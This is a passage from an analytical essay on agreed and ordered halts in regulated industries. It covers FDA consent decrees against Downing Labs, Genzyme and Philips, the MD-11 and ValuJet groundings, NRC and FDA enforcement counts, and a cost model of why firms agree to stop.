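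Downing had some protection against a mistaken order, because it normally had ten business days to object and the FDA then had to confirm, change or withdraw the order in writing. If the FDA confirmed the order, Downing had to obey it while asking the court for relief. Downing had to comply at once and could argue afterwards if the FDA stated that the matter raised significant public health concerns, while Morton Grove had to comply at once in every case.

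A court challenge would have been hard to win. Under both decrees, the judge can overturn an FDA decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a test that leaves reasonable disagreements to the agency. The judge looks only at the written record the FDA had when it decided, and the firm cannot demand documents or testimony.

#### Costs and damages

In the 1940s the government avoided injunctions partly because FDA staff had to police them constantly. A modern decree passes much of the cost of that supervision to the defendant. Besides paying for experts and auditors, Downing had to pay for the FDA's own work at $89.35 an hour for inspections and $107.09 an hour for analysis and review, plus travel. By 2022, the rates for Morton Grove were $105.46 and $126.24.

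These amounts are small next to the liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for each breach. Downing agreed to pay $10,000 for each violation, $10,000 for each day a violation continued, and the retail value of any drugs it had made or sold in breach of the decree or the law. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost $310,000, plus the value of any drugs. Morton Grove agreed to pay $5,000 a violation and $5,000 a day, plus the retail value of the drugs.

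The firm must pay the money when the FDA demands it under the decree. The government does not first have to prove a loss or persuade a judge that the firm is in contempt. Almost any breach of the decree can trigger the payment, including a missed deadline. The government can also ask for a finding of contempt, and if it wins, the firm pays the government's legal costs.

#### How the decree ends

The decree has no expiry date. After at least 60 months of continuous compliance that satisfied the FDA, Downing could ask the court to release it from the decree, and the government promised not to oppose the request. According to Weinman and colleagues, five years is the usual period.

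It is unclear when Downing's 60 months would start. They run from when the defendants have satisfied "all of their obligations under this Decree". Those obligations include five years of audits after the restart, so on a strict reading the firm could not use this clause until about ten years after reopening. The parties may have meant only the obligations that came before the restart, as in many decrees, but this decree does not include that limit.

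Morton Grove's decree contains no such promise. The court kept the power to modify it, so the company could presumably still ask for release, but the government would be free to object.

### Genzyme and drugs that patients could not do without

Downing's customers could probably find another compounder, but Genzyme was the sole supplier of several injected drugs for rare genetic disorders, including Cerezyme for Gaucher's disease and Fabrazyme for Fabry's disease (Healio, *FDA, Genzyme legal settlement may limit availability of thyrotropin alfa*, 2012). It made them at a plant in Allston, Massachusetts.

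An earlier interruption in production at Allston had caused serious shortages, especially of Cerezyme, then the only approved treatment for Gaucher's disease. When steel and rubber fragments were later found in batches of several drugs, the FDA let production continue to avoid more shortages, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *$175m fine for Genzyme after Allston troubles* (2010) reported.

The decree that Genzyme signed in May 2010 followed the same reasoning. Genzyme said it would keep shipping Cerezyme, Fabrazyme and Thyrogen, which doctors use in diagnosing thyroid cancer. At Allston, it had to stop only "fill and finish", the last stage of production, in which workers put the drug into vials and prepare it for sale. The company had until 28 November 2010 to move that work elsewhere for the American market and until 31 August 2011 for other countries, according to PharmTech (2010).

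Instead of imposing a wider halt, the government required Genzyme to pay $175 million of past profits at the outset. If the company missed either deadline for moving filling work out of Allston, it would owe 18.5 per cent of its revenue from any products it still filled there, according to BioCentury's *Genzyme, FDA finalize Consent Decree* (2010). Genzyme also had to repair the plant's quality systems, which it expected to take two to three years, and the FDA could charge it $15,000 a day for each affected drug if it missed the milestones. An outside consultancy, Quantic, would then oversee the company for five more years.

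Genzyme met the first deadline by moving the American filling work to its plant in Ireland and to a contractor, according to Bionity's *Genzyme Successfully Meets First Milestones of FDA Consent Decree*. The move also ended restrictions on marketing Thyrogen in the United States.

The upfront payment was open to a legal objection because nothing in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act expressly lets the government take a firm's past profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Since the late 1990s the government has argued that a court hearing an injunction case has this power anyway, as part of its general authority to do justice between the parties. A firm that agrees to pay in a decree does not find out whether a court would have ordered the payment. Weinman and colleagues describe three notable challenges to orders for disgorgement or restitution to customers, all of which the government won. They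 still considered the practice controversial, and noted that the government had seldom sought such payments in the years before they wrote.

### Philips Respironics and the limits of "stopped selling"

Philips Respironics makes breathing machines, many for use during sleep. In June 2021 it began recalling machines containing a sound-deadening foam that could degrade. Talks on a consent decree started in July 2022, and the parties announced in January 2024 that they had agreed on terms, according to Philips (2024). Medtrade's *The Philips Respironics Consent Decree* (2024) reports that the government filed its complaint on 4 April and the judge signed the decree on 9 April.

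Philips had said in January that it had agreed to stop selling certain devices in the United States, according to MedTech Dive. The actual terms are both broader and more qualified. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2024) prohibits Philips from making, holding or distributing any device at or from its Respironics sites in Pennsylvania, and from restarting a California plant that had already closed its production lines. It then makes a long list of exceptions. Philips may still:

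- make and sell devices that the FDA considers medically necessary;
- supply parts, accessories and servicing for machines already in use;
- make devices for testing and research;
- export devices, under conditions that put American patients first.

The decree controls the business closely, including its exports. Philips may not export a model needed for the recall until it has supplied that model to the registered American patients who were waiting for one before the decree. It must also be keeping up with current orders and have enough stock to meet expected American demand for the next twelve months.

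Before Philips can resume normal production, it must also meet the agreed targets for repairing, replacing or refunding the recalled machines. Separate experts must assess whether the replacement foam degrades, whether the new designs are sound and whether the factories comply. At Downing, by contrast, the government considered only whether the facility was fit to make drugs again.

A large company has more ways around an injunction than a single-location pharmacy. Philips may not move production from the restricted sites to an affiliate's factory unless the affiliate joins the decree. Its other breathing-device plants, including ones in China and Costa Rica, can keep running but must accept outside inspections. The FDA can also bring almost any other Philips device plant under the decree if an inspection there goes badly enough. The five individual defendants include Roy Jakobs, chief executive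 of the Dutch parent company. When a defendant leaves, Philips must nominate a replacement.

Philips agreed to liquidated damages of $15,000 per day and $15,000 per violation, plus twice the retail value of each illegal shipment. These rates are only one and a half times those for a single pharmacy in Dallas, and the total is capped at $20 million per calendar year. Philips can owe up to a further $10 million a year for missed repairs at its other breathing-device plants. A multinational company may find these sums a tolerable business expense.

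Until the FDA clears the restricted sites, Philips must also pay the Treasury a share of its net revenue from the medically necessary devices it sells under the exception, so the amount rises with its sales. The share was 10 per cent for the rest of 2024 and 12 per cent for 2025, and it has been 25 per cent since. On $100 million of such revenue in 2026, Philips would owe $25 million even if it complied fully with the decree. That is more than the yearly cap on its general liquidated damages.

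The exception for necessary products lets a firm keep selling its most important products, so the firm has less reason to hurry with its repairs. The FDA cannot easily threaten to stop those sales, because stopping them would hurt patients. This payment, a rising charge on revenue, partly solves the problem by making delay expensive without interrupting supply. It does not make the products safer in the meantime, so the decrees rely on experts and inspections for that.

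### What the firm gives up and what it gets

A firm that signs a consent decree gives up the chance to make the government prove its case at trial. It also accepts terms that may go further than those a judge would have imposed, such as payments from revenue, and agrees to follow FDA decisions that courts rarely overturn.

In return, the company avoids an admission. The Downing and Philips defendants consented without admitting the allegations, and the Morton Grove defendants neither admitted nor denied them and disclaimed all liability. This probably mattered a good deal to Philips, which was also facing civil litigation over the recalled machines. However, the decree settled only the claims in the complaint, and Philips expressly agreed that prosecutors could still bring criminal charges or sue for false claims on public money.

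The firm can also bargain over some of the decree's terms. According to Weinman and colleagues, the parties generally negotiate which sites and products the decree covers, which executives it names, how large the liquidated damages are and whether they are capped. A firm that loses at trial has much less say in these terms.

A company that signs a decree also learns what it must do to reopen. Philips called its decree a "roadmap" of actions and milestones, and Downing Labs said its agreement would enable it to resume making sterile drugs. But a company still has to pay its bills while it is closed. Cantrell Drug Company, another compounder, signed a decree in 2018 that closed it until it fixed its problems. It fixed them, but the FDA did not let it resume until five months after the judge signed the decree. By then Cantrell had declared bankruptcy, and it shut down soon afterwards.

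## Voluntary groundings by airlines

Cantrell Drug Company could not reopen until the FDA gave permission. An airline, by contrast, can ground some of its own planes without asking anyone and, unless the FAA intervenes, can fly them again whenever it likes.

### The airline's responsibility for its planes

The government's maintenance rules for airlines make each airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft, or roughly their fitness to fly safely (eCFR, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, 2026). An airline may hire another company to maintain its planes, but it stays responsible for their airworthiness. It must have a maintenance programme that ensures every plane it releases to service is airworthy.

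These rules set conditions for putting a plane into service but don't require an airline to seek approval for keeping one on the ground. An airline with serious doubts about a plane could hardly meet its responsibility without grounding it. The rules also protect some decisions to stop from commercial pressure. Only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager in overall charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector who rejects work that requires an inspection. An airline that grounds a fleet applies the same judgement to every plane of one type.

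The FAA's routine powers over maintenance are slower. If the agency finds an airline's programme inadequate, it can require changes, but the airline has 30 days to ask it to reconsider. A request suspends the requirement except in an emergency.

An airline that stops flying altogether may not resume until the Department of Transportation has again found it fit, as the department's *Final Order* (1996) on the airline ValuJet explains. UPS and FedEx did not come close to this in November 2025, because the MD-11s they grounded made up only about 9 per cent of UPS's fleet and 4 per cent of FedEx's. A small airline with a single type of plane would face a harder choice, since grounding that type would mean shutting down and applying to reopen.

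### What a manufacturer's recommendation is worth

An airline may know its own planes well but not know how other planes of the same type are holding up. The manufacturer has the design data and hears from many operators, so airlines have good reason to take its recommendations seriously, though they usually have no legal duty to follow them.

Manufacturers normally send out advice about defects and maintenance in service bulletins. *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023), an FAA leaflet for private owners, explains that a bulletin is only advice, even if the manufacturer has marked it "Mandatory" or "Emergency", unless the FAA includes it in an airworthiness directive. An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. In 2017 a small Cessna with faulty fuel gauges ran out of fuel and crashed. The manufacturer had issued a "mandatory"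 bulletin calling for regular checks of the gauges, but the plane's logbooks contained no record of them.

The FAA says that whether a manufacturer's instruction is mandatory for an airline can depend on the type of operation. For example, an airline must follow its own maintenance manual, so an instruction included in that manual could bind it. But the general principle is the same for airlines. Shackelford, a law firm, quotes the FAA as stating that a manufacturer's method is not mandatory unless a regulatory document, such as a directive, specifically requires it.

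Boeing recommended that airlines stop flying the MD-11 while its engineers did more analysis, but it did not tell them to make a repair. An airline that kept flying would not have broken a rule merely by ignoring Boeing, but it would still have been responsible for its own conclusion that the planes were airworthy.

Waiting for the manufacturer's advice is risky because the manufacturer may be wrong. By 2011 Boeing had documented four failures, on three different planes, of a part that helps hold the MD-11's engines to its wings. It decided then that such a failure would not endanger a flight, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS* (2026). The airlines therefore received no recommendation to stop flying the MD-11 until after a fatal crash.

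### The MD-11 from crash to directive

A UPS plane bound for Honolulu crashed at Louisville on 4 November 2025 after its left engine came off the wing, along with the pylon that attached it. The plane hit businesses near the airport, killing three pilots and twelve people on the ground.

When Boeing made its recommendation on 7 November, UPS grounded its MD-11s "effective immediately", and FedEx said it was grounding its own during a safety review, as Golden and Schreiner reported. No one yet knew why the engine had come off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, did not publish its preliminary findings until 20 November.

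Counts of the MD-11 fleet differ. The aviation data firm Cirium counted 57 freighters in operation on 5 November, according to Air Cargo News. FedEx had 27, UPS had 26 and Western Global Airlines, a small Florida carrier, had four. Another 51 were in storage. By this count, FedEx and UPS grounded 53 of the 57 active planes, or 93 per cent, within hours of Boeing's advice.

It is unclear whether Western Global also grounded its four planes. They may well have been on the ground by Friday night, but the company did not answer reporters' questions that weekend, and WTOP News found that it had still made no public comment by May 2026.

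The FAA's grounding order of Saturday 8 November was emergency airworthiness directive 2025-23-51. An emergency directive takes effect when an owner or operator receives it. The FAA normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind anyone, but it may skip this step if it finds good cause. It did so here because it decided that the danger was too urgent to wait. The FAA invited comments in the Federal Register version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), when the order was already in force.

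### What the directive added

In *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*, Kulisch wrote that the FAA's order "formalizes the voluntary decision" by UPS and FedEx. That fairly describes the effect on their planes that day, since none was flying anyway. But the order also changed who was bound and took the decision to restart away from the airlines.

The directive applied to Western Global as well as to UPS and FedEx, regardless of what Western Global had decided about Boeing's advice. It also covered planes in storage. The FAA estimated that it affected 109 U.S.-registered aircraft, nearly twice as many as Cirium had counted in operation. An airline's announcement applies only to planes the airline controls, so a buyer could have taken an MD-11 out of storage and flown it without violating any airline's commitment. The directive would have barred that buyer from flying it.

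Neither airline's statement had said exactly what would have to happen before flights resumed. The directive required operators to inspect and correct their planes using a method approved by the manager of one FAA branch. The FAA did not specify the method and could not estimate what compliance would cost, and the cause of the crash was still under investigation. The order therefore grounded the type indefinitely, until someone developed a repair that the FAA would approve.

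The directive also restricted special flight permits, which can allow an operator to move a plane that does not meet the usual airworthiness requirements, for instance to a repair base. Operators needed the FAA's specific approval to get one. The FAA allowed a unit within Boeing, to which it had delegated some of its powers, to approve alternative repair methods that met certain conditions. Boeing, which had recommended the halt, could therefore help set the terms for ending it, within the FAA's limits.

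Six days after the first directive, the FAA replaced it with another, 2025-23-53, which added the DC-10 and the MD-10, older models related to the MD-11 with similar engine pylons. This raised the number of affected American aircraft to 167. Boeing's public recommendation had covered only the MD-11 freighter. The FAA could extend the halt to other models as soon as it saw that they shared the problem, without waiting for each owner to agree.

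### How the grounding ended

The MD-11s were grounded for about six months, under the FAA's order for all but the first day. During that time the two airlines wanted different things. UPS's chief executive announced in late January that the company would speed up the retirement of its MD-11s, which had begun in 2023. UPS later said that the retirement was complete, which made its grounding permanent.

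FedEx wanted its planes back. The year before, it had postponed their retirement from 2028 to 2032 because it planned to carry more heavy freight. It had said the grounding could cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. In March its finance chief told investors he expected the planes to return towards the end of the quarter, as TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight* reported. Without an FAA directive, FedEx could lawfully have resumed flying whenever it was satisfied with the repair. It might have waited just as long, but it would have been deciding for itself whether the planes were safe while losing that much money.

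By then investigators had found fatigue cracks in a spherical bearing in the mount that held the pylon to the wing. FedEx and Boeing developed a new part, and Boeing proposed a procedure for returning the planes to service, which the FAA approved in May 2026. Operators had to replace the bearing on each plane before flying it and inspect the engine attachments more closely afterwards. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx made a test flight from Memphis and flew two planes commercially the next day.

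The decision had critics on both sides. Morgan McGarvey, a Kentucky congressman, had urged the FAA in April to ground the MD-11 permanently. McGarvey (2026) pointed to at least ten accidents since 1990 that had destroyed one of the planes, and argued that the FAA could issue another directive or revoke the design's certificate. He also cited UPS retiring its MD-11s as evidence that operators had lost confidence in the plane, although UPS described the retirement as part of modernising its fleet. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, thought the planes should be flying again and was surprised it had taken so long, given how quickly the NTSB had identified the main concerns.

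Guzzetti was better placed to judge the engineering. The type's general accident record, which includes accidents unrelated to engine mounts, is a reason to consider retiring the plane but is weak evidence of whether the new bearing works. But McGarvey's letter illustrates an advantage of an ordered halt, because he could address a public official who could be held to legal duties. If the grounding had remained voluntary, he would have been asking FedEx to give up its own planes.

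The return was slow because FedEx had to repair each plane and retrain its pilots. It planned to remove the pylons from the planes wherever they were parked around the world and ship the pylons to Memphis or Indianapolis for the work. Nearly two months after the FAA's approval, only four planes were flying, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx*. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported that FedEx said it had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service by 30 September. By early December it was using 24 of 28, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026).

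### Why voluntary groundings are quick and incomplete

The MD-11 grounding is a single case, but other groundings of a whole type are likely to resemble it because much of its course followed from the legal position of airlines. UPS could ground its planes at once because it needed nobody's approval, and it could have reversed its decision on Saturday morning for the same reason. Each airline decides only for its own planes, so a voluntary grounding covers a whole type only if every operator joins.

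A regulator that can ground an aircraft type has a strong reason to do so even when the largest operators have already stopped flying it. The order costs those operators little on the first day. It grounds the aircraft of any operator still flying the type and prevents the others from resuming before the regulator is satisfied. The voluntary phase is therefore probably short when the regulator shares the airlines' view of the danger. If the regulator were unconvinced, the phase could last much longer, but only while the airlines were willing to keep losing money.

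The voluntary phase was still useful, regardless of how long the two airlines would have kept their word. They kept 53 planes on the ground for roughly a day without an order, when nobody could rule out another engine coming off.

### ValuJet in 1996

Officials also described the shutdown of ValuJet as something the airline had agreed to, but it worked quite differently. The low-fare carrier had begun flying in October 1993 and grown very fast. On 11 May 1996, its Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA had been conducting a special review of the airline since February, which it sped up and intensified after the crash.

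On Monday 17 June the FAA announced that ValuJet would stop flying that night. "We asked them to cease operations and they agreed to do so," said David Hinson, the head of the FAA, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *ValuJet Grounds All Planes* (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet to Stop Flying Till It Fixes Deficiencies* (1996) reported Hinson as saying that the inspection had found maintenance problems throughout the airline and that ValuJet had failed to establish the airworthiness of its aircraft. Because the problem was ValuJet's maintenance rather than the design of its DC-9s, the FAA had to deal with the airline, and a directive grounding every DC-9 would have made no sense.

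Aviation Week's *FAA Consent Decree With ValuJet Requires Three-Part Program* reported that the parties signed the agreement as a consent order, and that ValuJet had to pay $2 million towards the FAA's inspection and review costs. The airline also had to revise its operating manuals and develop new training. Unlike UPS and FedEx, ValuJet gave up control of its restart at the outset. It suspended operations and had to show the FAA that it was still qualified to hold an operating certificate.

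#### How voluntary it was

Accounts of the shutdown differ. Hinson called it an agreement. Lopez, in the trade press, wrote that the FAA had forced ValuJet to cease operations. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, later stated in a release that the FAA had "grounded" the airline. ValuJet accepted the terms, which makes this a negotiated halt, but at the request of an agency that could take away its right to fly.

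It is less certain whether the FAA had an order ready to sign if ValuJet refused, and Hinson's statement does not settle the question. But the FAA was plainly willing to act against airlines that summer. It had curtailed the flights of another low-cost carrier, Kiwi, within about a week of the ValuJet announcement, and on 2 September the FAA (1996) issued an emergency order suspending a third airline, Rich. ValuJet's managers had good reason to expect an order if they refused.

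Some members of Congress asked why the FAA had not acted sooner. At a hearing on 25 June, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996), Representative James Oberstar said that the consent order cited 34 incidents, at least 13 of which had taken place before the crash. In February a memo from FAA headquarters staff had recommended that the agency consider immediately recertifying ValuJet, but the memo had not reached Hinson. Representative Bud Shuster, who chaired the full committee, said that Hinson had assured him on 11 June that the airline was safe. Six days later Hinson announced the shutdown. Shuster suspected political motives and asked why the FAA had not imposed a fine instead.

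Oberstar's evidence is more useful than Shuster's suspicion, for which the hearing record offers little support beyond the timing of a White House meeting. ValuJet stopped flying on the day the FAA announced the agreement, 37 days after the crash and four months after the memo. The agreement stopped the airline quickly once the FAA had decided to act, but it could not shorten the time the FAA took to decide.

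#### A restart in stages

ValuJet needed two approvals to fly again. The FAA returned its operating certificate on 29 August, 73 days after the shutdown. Because the airline had stopped all operations, the Department of Transportation also had to find it fit again. The department issued a tentative finding the same day and gave the public seven days to object.

Sixteen of the twenty parties that responded opposed the finding. The Association of Flight Attendants, which represented ValuJet's cabin crew, argued that the airline could not be fit while its chairman, Robert Priddy, and its president, Lewis Jordan, remained in charge. It wanted an oral hearing on their competence, but the department confirmed its finding on 26 September on the basis of the written submissions. The union still had a formal right to object before the restart, which Friends of the Earth had struggled to establish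 at San Onofre. The union's right came from the law on airline fitness and would have applied even if ValuJet had closed without any agreement.

ValuJet was much smaller when it returned. Before the shutdown it had flown 51 planes to 31 cities. The FAA now limited it to nine planes and four cities, rising to 15 planes and 18 cities within four weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights*. Any further growth needed the regulators' approval. In late December, six months after ValuJet had agreed to a temporary halt, the FAA refused to let it add aircraft or resume flights from Atlanta to Dallas/Fort Worth and two cities in Florida, though it allowed the airline to serve those routes with chartered planes, Flight International reported.

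## How common agreed halts are, and why firms accept them

The available figures do not show how often firms agree to halt, because they count letters, orders and lawsuits, many of which do not involve a halt. Finding out would require counting every halt in a given period and sorting them by how they began. ValuJet, Westinghouse and Downing Labs all agreed to stop, or to stay stopped, but these are well-known cases and may not be typical.

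### Letters and orders at the NRC

The fullest count of confirmatory action letters (CALs) dates from 2012, when the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* found about 195 letters issued between January 2000 and April 2011, or roughly 17 a year. The recipients ranged from nuclear power plants to a real estate company that had unlicensed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a building.

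The true total may be higher. NRC offices were supposed to list every letter they sent, with the reason for it and the date the recipient finished the work, but none kept a complete list. The auditors found more letters than the offices had reported, and some letters shared a number. A 2004 audit by the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which the office later forgot it had done, had found similar problems.

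Few of the auditors' examples look like halts. One letter dealt with inattentive security guards, and another with a medical licensee that had a broken lock and no radiation safety officer. But when the NRC created these letters in 1974, under the name Immediate Action Letters, it used them partly to record that a recipient had voluntarily agreed to stop operating until it had fixed a problem. The NRC still sends CALs. TRTR, an association of research reactors, lists one sent to Kansas State University in February 2024 about its research reactor, but there seems to be no total for recent years.

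Orders are easier to count, and the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 describes five, none of them issued to a reactor operator. Three were confirmatory orders that came out of mediation. The other two were unilateral. One imposed a fine of $17,500, and the other banned a manager at an inspection company from NRC-licensed work for three years.

By that count, firms agreed to three of the five orders, but the agreed orders do not appear to have halted anything. Curium, which handles medical isotopes, promised wide-ranging changes to its procedures after a contaminated component left a shielded cell and spread radioactive material across the site. Another company settled a case about falsified calibration certificates. The NRC imposed the only clear halt, which stopped one manager's licensed work.

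The figures for 2025 are less detailed. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, its category for more serious cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Of these, 56 were notices of violation without a fine, 12 were notices with a fine, and the other three were presumably orders. The NRC issued at least one confirmatory order that year, to the Quad Cities nuclear plant in July.

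Most NRC halts are probably agreed, but the margin is uncertain. If only one CAL in ten records a halt and the NRC still sends about 17 a year, there would be one or two agreed halts a year, compared with no unilateral order that shut down a firm in 2024. With numbers this small, a few shutdown orders in a single year could reverse the result. Neither count includes licensees that shut down on their own initiative, without a letter or an order, and including them would raise the agreed share.

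### Lawsuits and seizures at the FDA

FDA injunction cases are easier to count, because each one begins with a public lawsuit. Weinman and colleagues found 93 cases filed between January 2013 and mid-November 2020. Five were still in court when they wrote. In 86 of the other 88, the government had obtained a consent decree or another permanent injunction.

They did not report how many of the 86 were consent decrees. They do say that settlement is still the most common outcome, and they cite an FDA lawyer who said in 1980 that every injunction case in his time at the agency had ended in a consent decree. The agreed share of finished cases is therefore probably well over half, but the 86 may include cases that did not end in agreement.

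More than half of these cases, 52, involved food or dietary supplements, and another 13 involved drug compounders. Only nine were like Genzyme's and Philips's, brought against mainstream makers of human drugs or devices over manufacturing quality. The yearly number fell sharply in 2020, to five by mid-November, probably in part because of the pandemic, so the earlier rate may not reflect the current one.

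A count that starts with lawsuits leaves out firms that stopped before being sued. If Downing Labs had satisfied the FDA after suspending its sterile production, there might have been no lawsuit, and the halt would be missing from the count. Weinman and colleagues think that the threat of a decree is often enough to make a firm comply. Including those firms would increase the share of halts that were agreed, perhaps by a lot.

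Counting seizures lowers the share of halts that are agreed. A court can order marshals to seize goods without the owner's consent, and a seizure arguably counts as a halt because it stops a product. In the first ten years of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the government brought 153 injunction cases and 19,348 seizures. On those figures, the claim that most halts are agreed was badly wrong for the FDA in the 1940s. Whether it is still wrong depends on how many seizures the agency makes now.

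Some seizures are also hard to classify. If nobody claims the goods, the government wins by default, so the owner has neither agreed nor fought. The FDA tells its staff that they can seize goods to get control of them quickly and then try to negotiate a consent decree with the firm. A count of decrees would include such a case as an agreement, although the halt began without the firm's consent.

### Airlines

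The FAA publishes its airworthiness directives, but an airline may never announce that it has parked a plane. A researcher could therefore count the ordered groundings but find only the most newsworthy voluntary ones, which would exaggerate the share that were ordered. The researcher would also have to sort the directives, because many only require an inspection or repair by a certain date, without grounding the aircraft.

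The MD-11 grounding can support either side of the argument. It counts as negotiated because of how it began, but the FAA's order accounted for nearly all of its length. The planes that UPS and FedEx had been flying made up almost the whole active American fleet, but less than half of the aircraft covered by the first directive and less than a third of those covered by the second. The two lower shares may understate the airlines' part in the grounding, because they leave out any stored planes the airlines owned.

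Aviation is probably an exception only for dangers that affect a whole type of aircraft. In those cases, an order is likely to follow any voluntary grounding and to be the main reason the planes stay on the ground. For a single plane with a suspected fault, the airline's own decision to ground it must be far more common than an FAA order.

### Three theories of agreement under threat

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, explained how divorcing couples settle without a trial. Each spouse has some idea of what a court would award if the talks failed, and neither has much reason to accept less. The law therefore shapes the settlement even when no judge decides the dispute. A drug maker that receives a draft consent decree similarly compares it with what it could expect from a trial.

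The main criticism of Mnookin and Kornhauser's account is that people often settle disputes without thinking about the law. Robert Ellickson, in *Order Without Law* (1991), studied ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, and found that they generally dealt with damage by stray cattle according to local norms, which did not always match their legal rights. But Mnookin and Kornhauser also considered influences other than the law: the parties' preferences, their attitudes to risk, the cost of a dispute and strategic behaviour. Ellickson's objection is also weaker for reactor operators and drug makers than for ranchers, because these firms employ specialists to tell them what the regulator can do.

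The second theory concerns the order in which a regulator uses its powers. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings and penalties if the firm does not cooperate. The power to suspend or revoke a licence sits at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators can do more by persuasion when firms know that severe sanctions are available.

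If they are right, a low number of orders is poor evidence that orders are unimportant. The NRC may have issued only five orders in 2024 because firms understand its power to issue them so well that it seldom needs to use it. It could also have issued so few because it is reluctant to use its powers, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued, among other criticisms of the pyramid, that starting gently and escalating step by step is inappropriate when the potential harm is catastrophic, and that firms may be responding to pressures other than the regulator's. Braithwaite answers the first point by saying that starting at the base is a presumption, which a regulator can set aside when the danger is great enough. The US FDA, for example, can skip the warning letter in an urgent case.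 The second point is harder to answer because outsiders can seldom see why a firm stopped.

An agreed halt is also hard to place on the pyramid. It can close a plant as completely as a suspended licence, a sanction near the top, but the regulator obtains it through the cooperative methods at the base. Cooperating may therefore cost the firm a great deal, which raises the question of what the firm expects to happen if it refuses.

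Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends regulators who state such expectations explicitly without starting a formal proceeding, for instance in a warning letter or a private meeting. Wu thought this could be the best approach in a fast-changing industry, where an agency may know too little to write a lasting rule but cannot responsibly do nothing. His reasoning also applies to the MD-11 crash, although the uncertainty there was of a different kind. On the Friday, nobody knew why the engine had come off, and a request to stop would have required much less knowledge than a rule about how to repair the plane.

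Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), objected that this kind of pressure avoids both public procedure and court review. A firm that gives in never finds out whether the agency could have carried out its threat. Friends of the Earth made a similar complaint at San Onofre, on behalf of the public rather than the firm. Wu, however, meant threats for a period of uncertainty, not as a permanent replacement for rules. That is a reasonable defence of a short halt, but a weaker one when an informal arrangement lasts two years, as the letter at Davis-Besse did.

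### When agreement costs less than refusal

A simple rule brings these ideas together. Let A be the cost to the firm of the agreed halt, and let B be what stopping would save the firm itself, for example by avoiding liability for an accident or keeping its customers' trust. Agreement then costs the firm A − B. If it refuses, there is a probability p that the authority will order a halt, which would cost the firm O. Otherwise it carries on as before. The expected cost of refusing is p × O, so the firm agrees if

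A − B < p × O

Suppose A is 40, B is 10 and O is 100, in millions of dollars. Agreeing costs a net 30, so the firm agrees once p, the chance of an order, exceeds 0.3. If p is 0.2, refusing costs 20 on average and the firm refuses. If p is 0.5, refusing costs 50 on average and the firm agrees. If there is no chance of an order, the firm stops only if B exceeds A, which it does not here.

An ordered halt might also prevent an accident, so O has to be the cost after subtracting any such savings. It should include whatever makes an order worse than an agreement, such as legal fees, penalties, bad publicity or stricter restart conditions. The threshold for p is (A − B) ÷ O, and it moves a good deal when the circumstances change:

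| Situation | A | B | O | The firm agrees if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 10 | 100 | 0.30 |
| An order would be twice as costly | 40 | 10 | 200 | 0.15 |
| An order would cost no more than the agreement | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.75 |
| The plant is already shut for maintenance | 15 | 10 | 100 | 0.05 |

The last row may explain why agreement came easily at several nuclear plants. Westinghouse and FirstEnergy had already stopped for other reasons when they made their promises, so A covered only the extra time of closure. A licensee that knows the NRC's test for sending a CAL will also assume that p is high once the agency asks for a commitment, because an order is the likely alternative.

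With the FDA, p can stay low for years and then rise quickly. The agency sues few of the many firms it inspects, so a firm that has just received a warning letter may reasonably doubt that it will end up in court. Once government lawyers send a draft decree, the firm's prospects are much worse, because the government wins nearly every case it files. Downing Labs fits this pattern, since it twice refused the FDA's requests for a recall before signing its decree.

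For UPS and FedEx, B may have been large enough to justify stopping even without the FAA. Their MD-11s were a small part of their fleets, while a second crash would have been disastrous for either airline. If so, their halt was one of the rare ones that do not depend on a backstop power, though they may also have expected an order.

The rule also limits how much a regulator can demand. A firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than B + p × O. In the example, that limit is 40 when p is 0.3 and 100 when p is 0.9. A regulator with a credible threat is therefore more likely to get an agreement and can also get a stricter one. This would help explain why, as the NRC reports, mediation typically produces broader corrective action than the normal enforcement process.

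#### What a firm gets for signing

The NRC also makes signing more attractive by forgoing some enforcement action. In return for Curium's commitments, it neither cited nor fined the company for ten apparent violations. It made a similar bargain with a reactor licensee whose fuel had overheated and been damaged, agreeing to take no further enforcement action over the violations.

Fines alone can hardly explain why firms accept these terms. The NRC proposed 14 fines in 2024, totalling $188,000, an average of about $13,400, and none was for a reactor operator. Firms may care more about keeping a clean record. The NRC can waive the fine for a firm's first non-wilful violation of a certain severity in two years, or in its last two inspections if that period is longer, so a company that avoids a citation now probably has a better chance of leniency next time. However, a firm that agrees to terms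 may still be fined. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2022 lists two confirmatory orders that came with fines.

### Why regulators accept a promise

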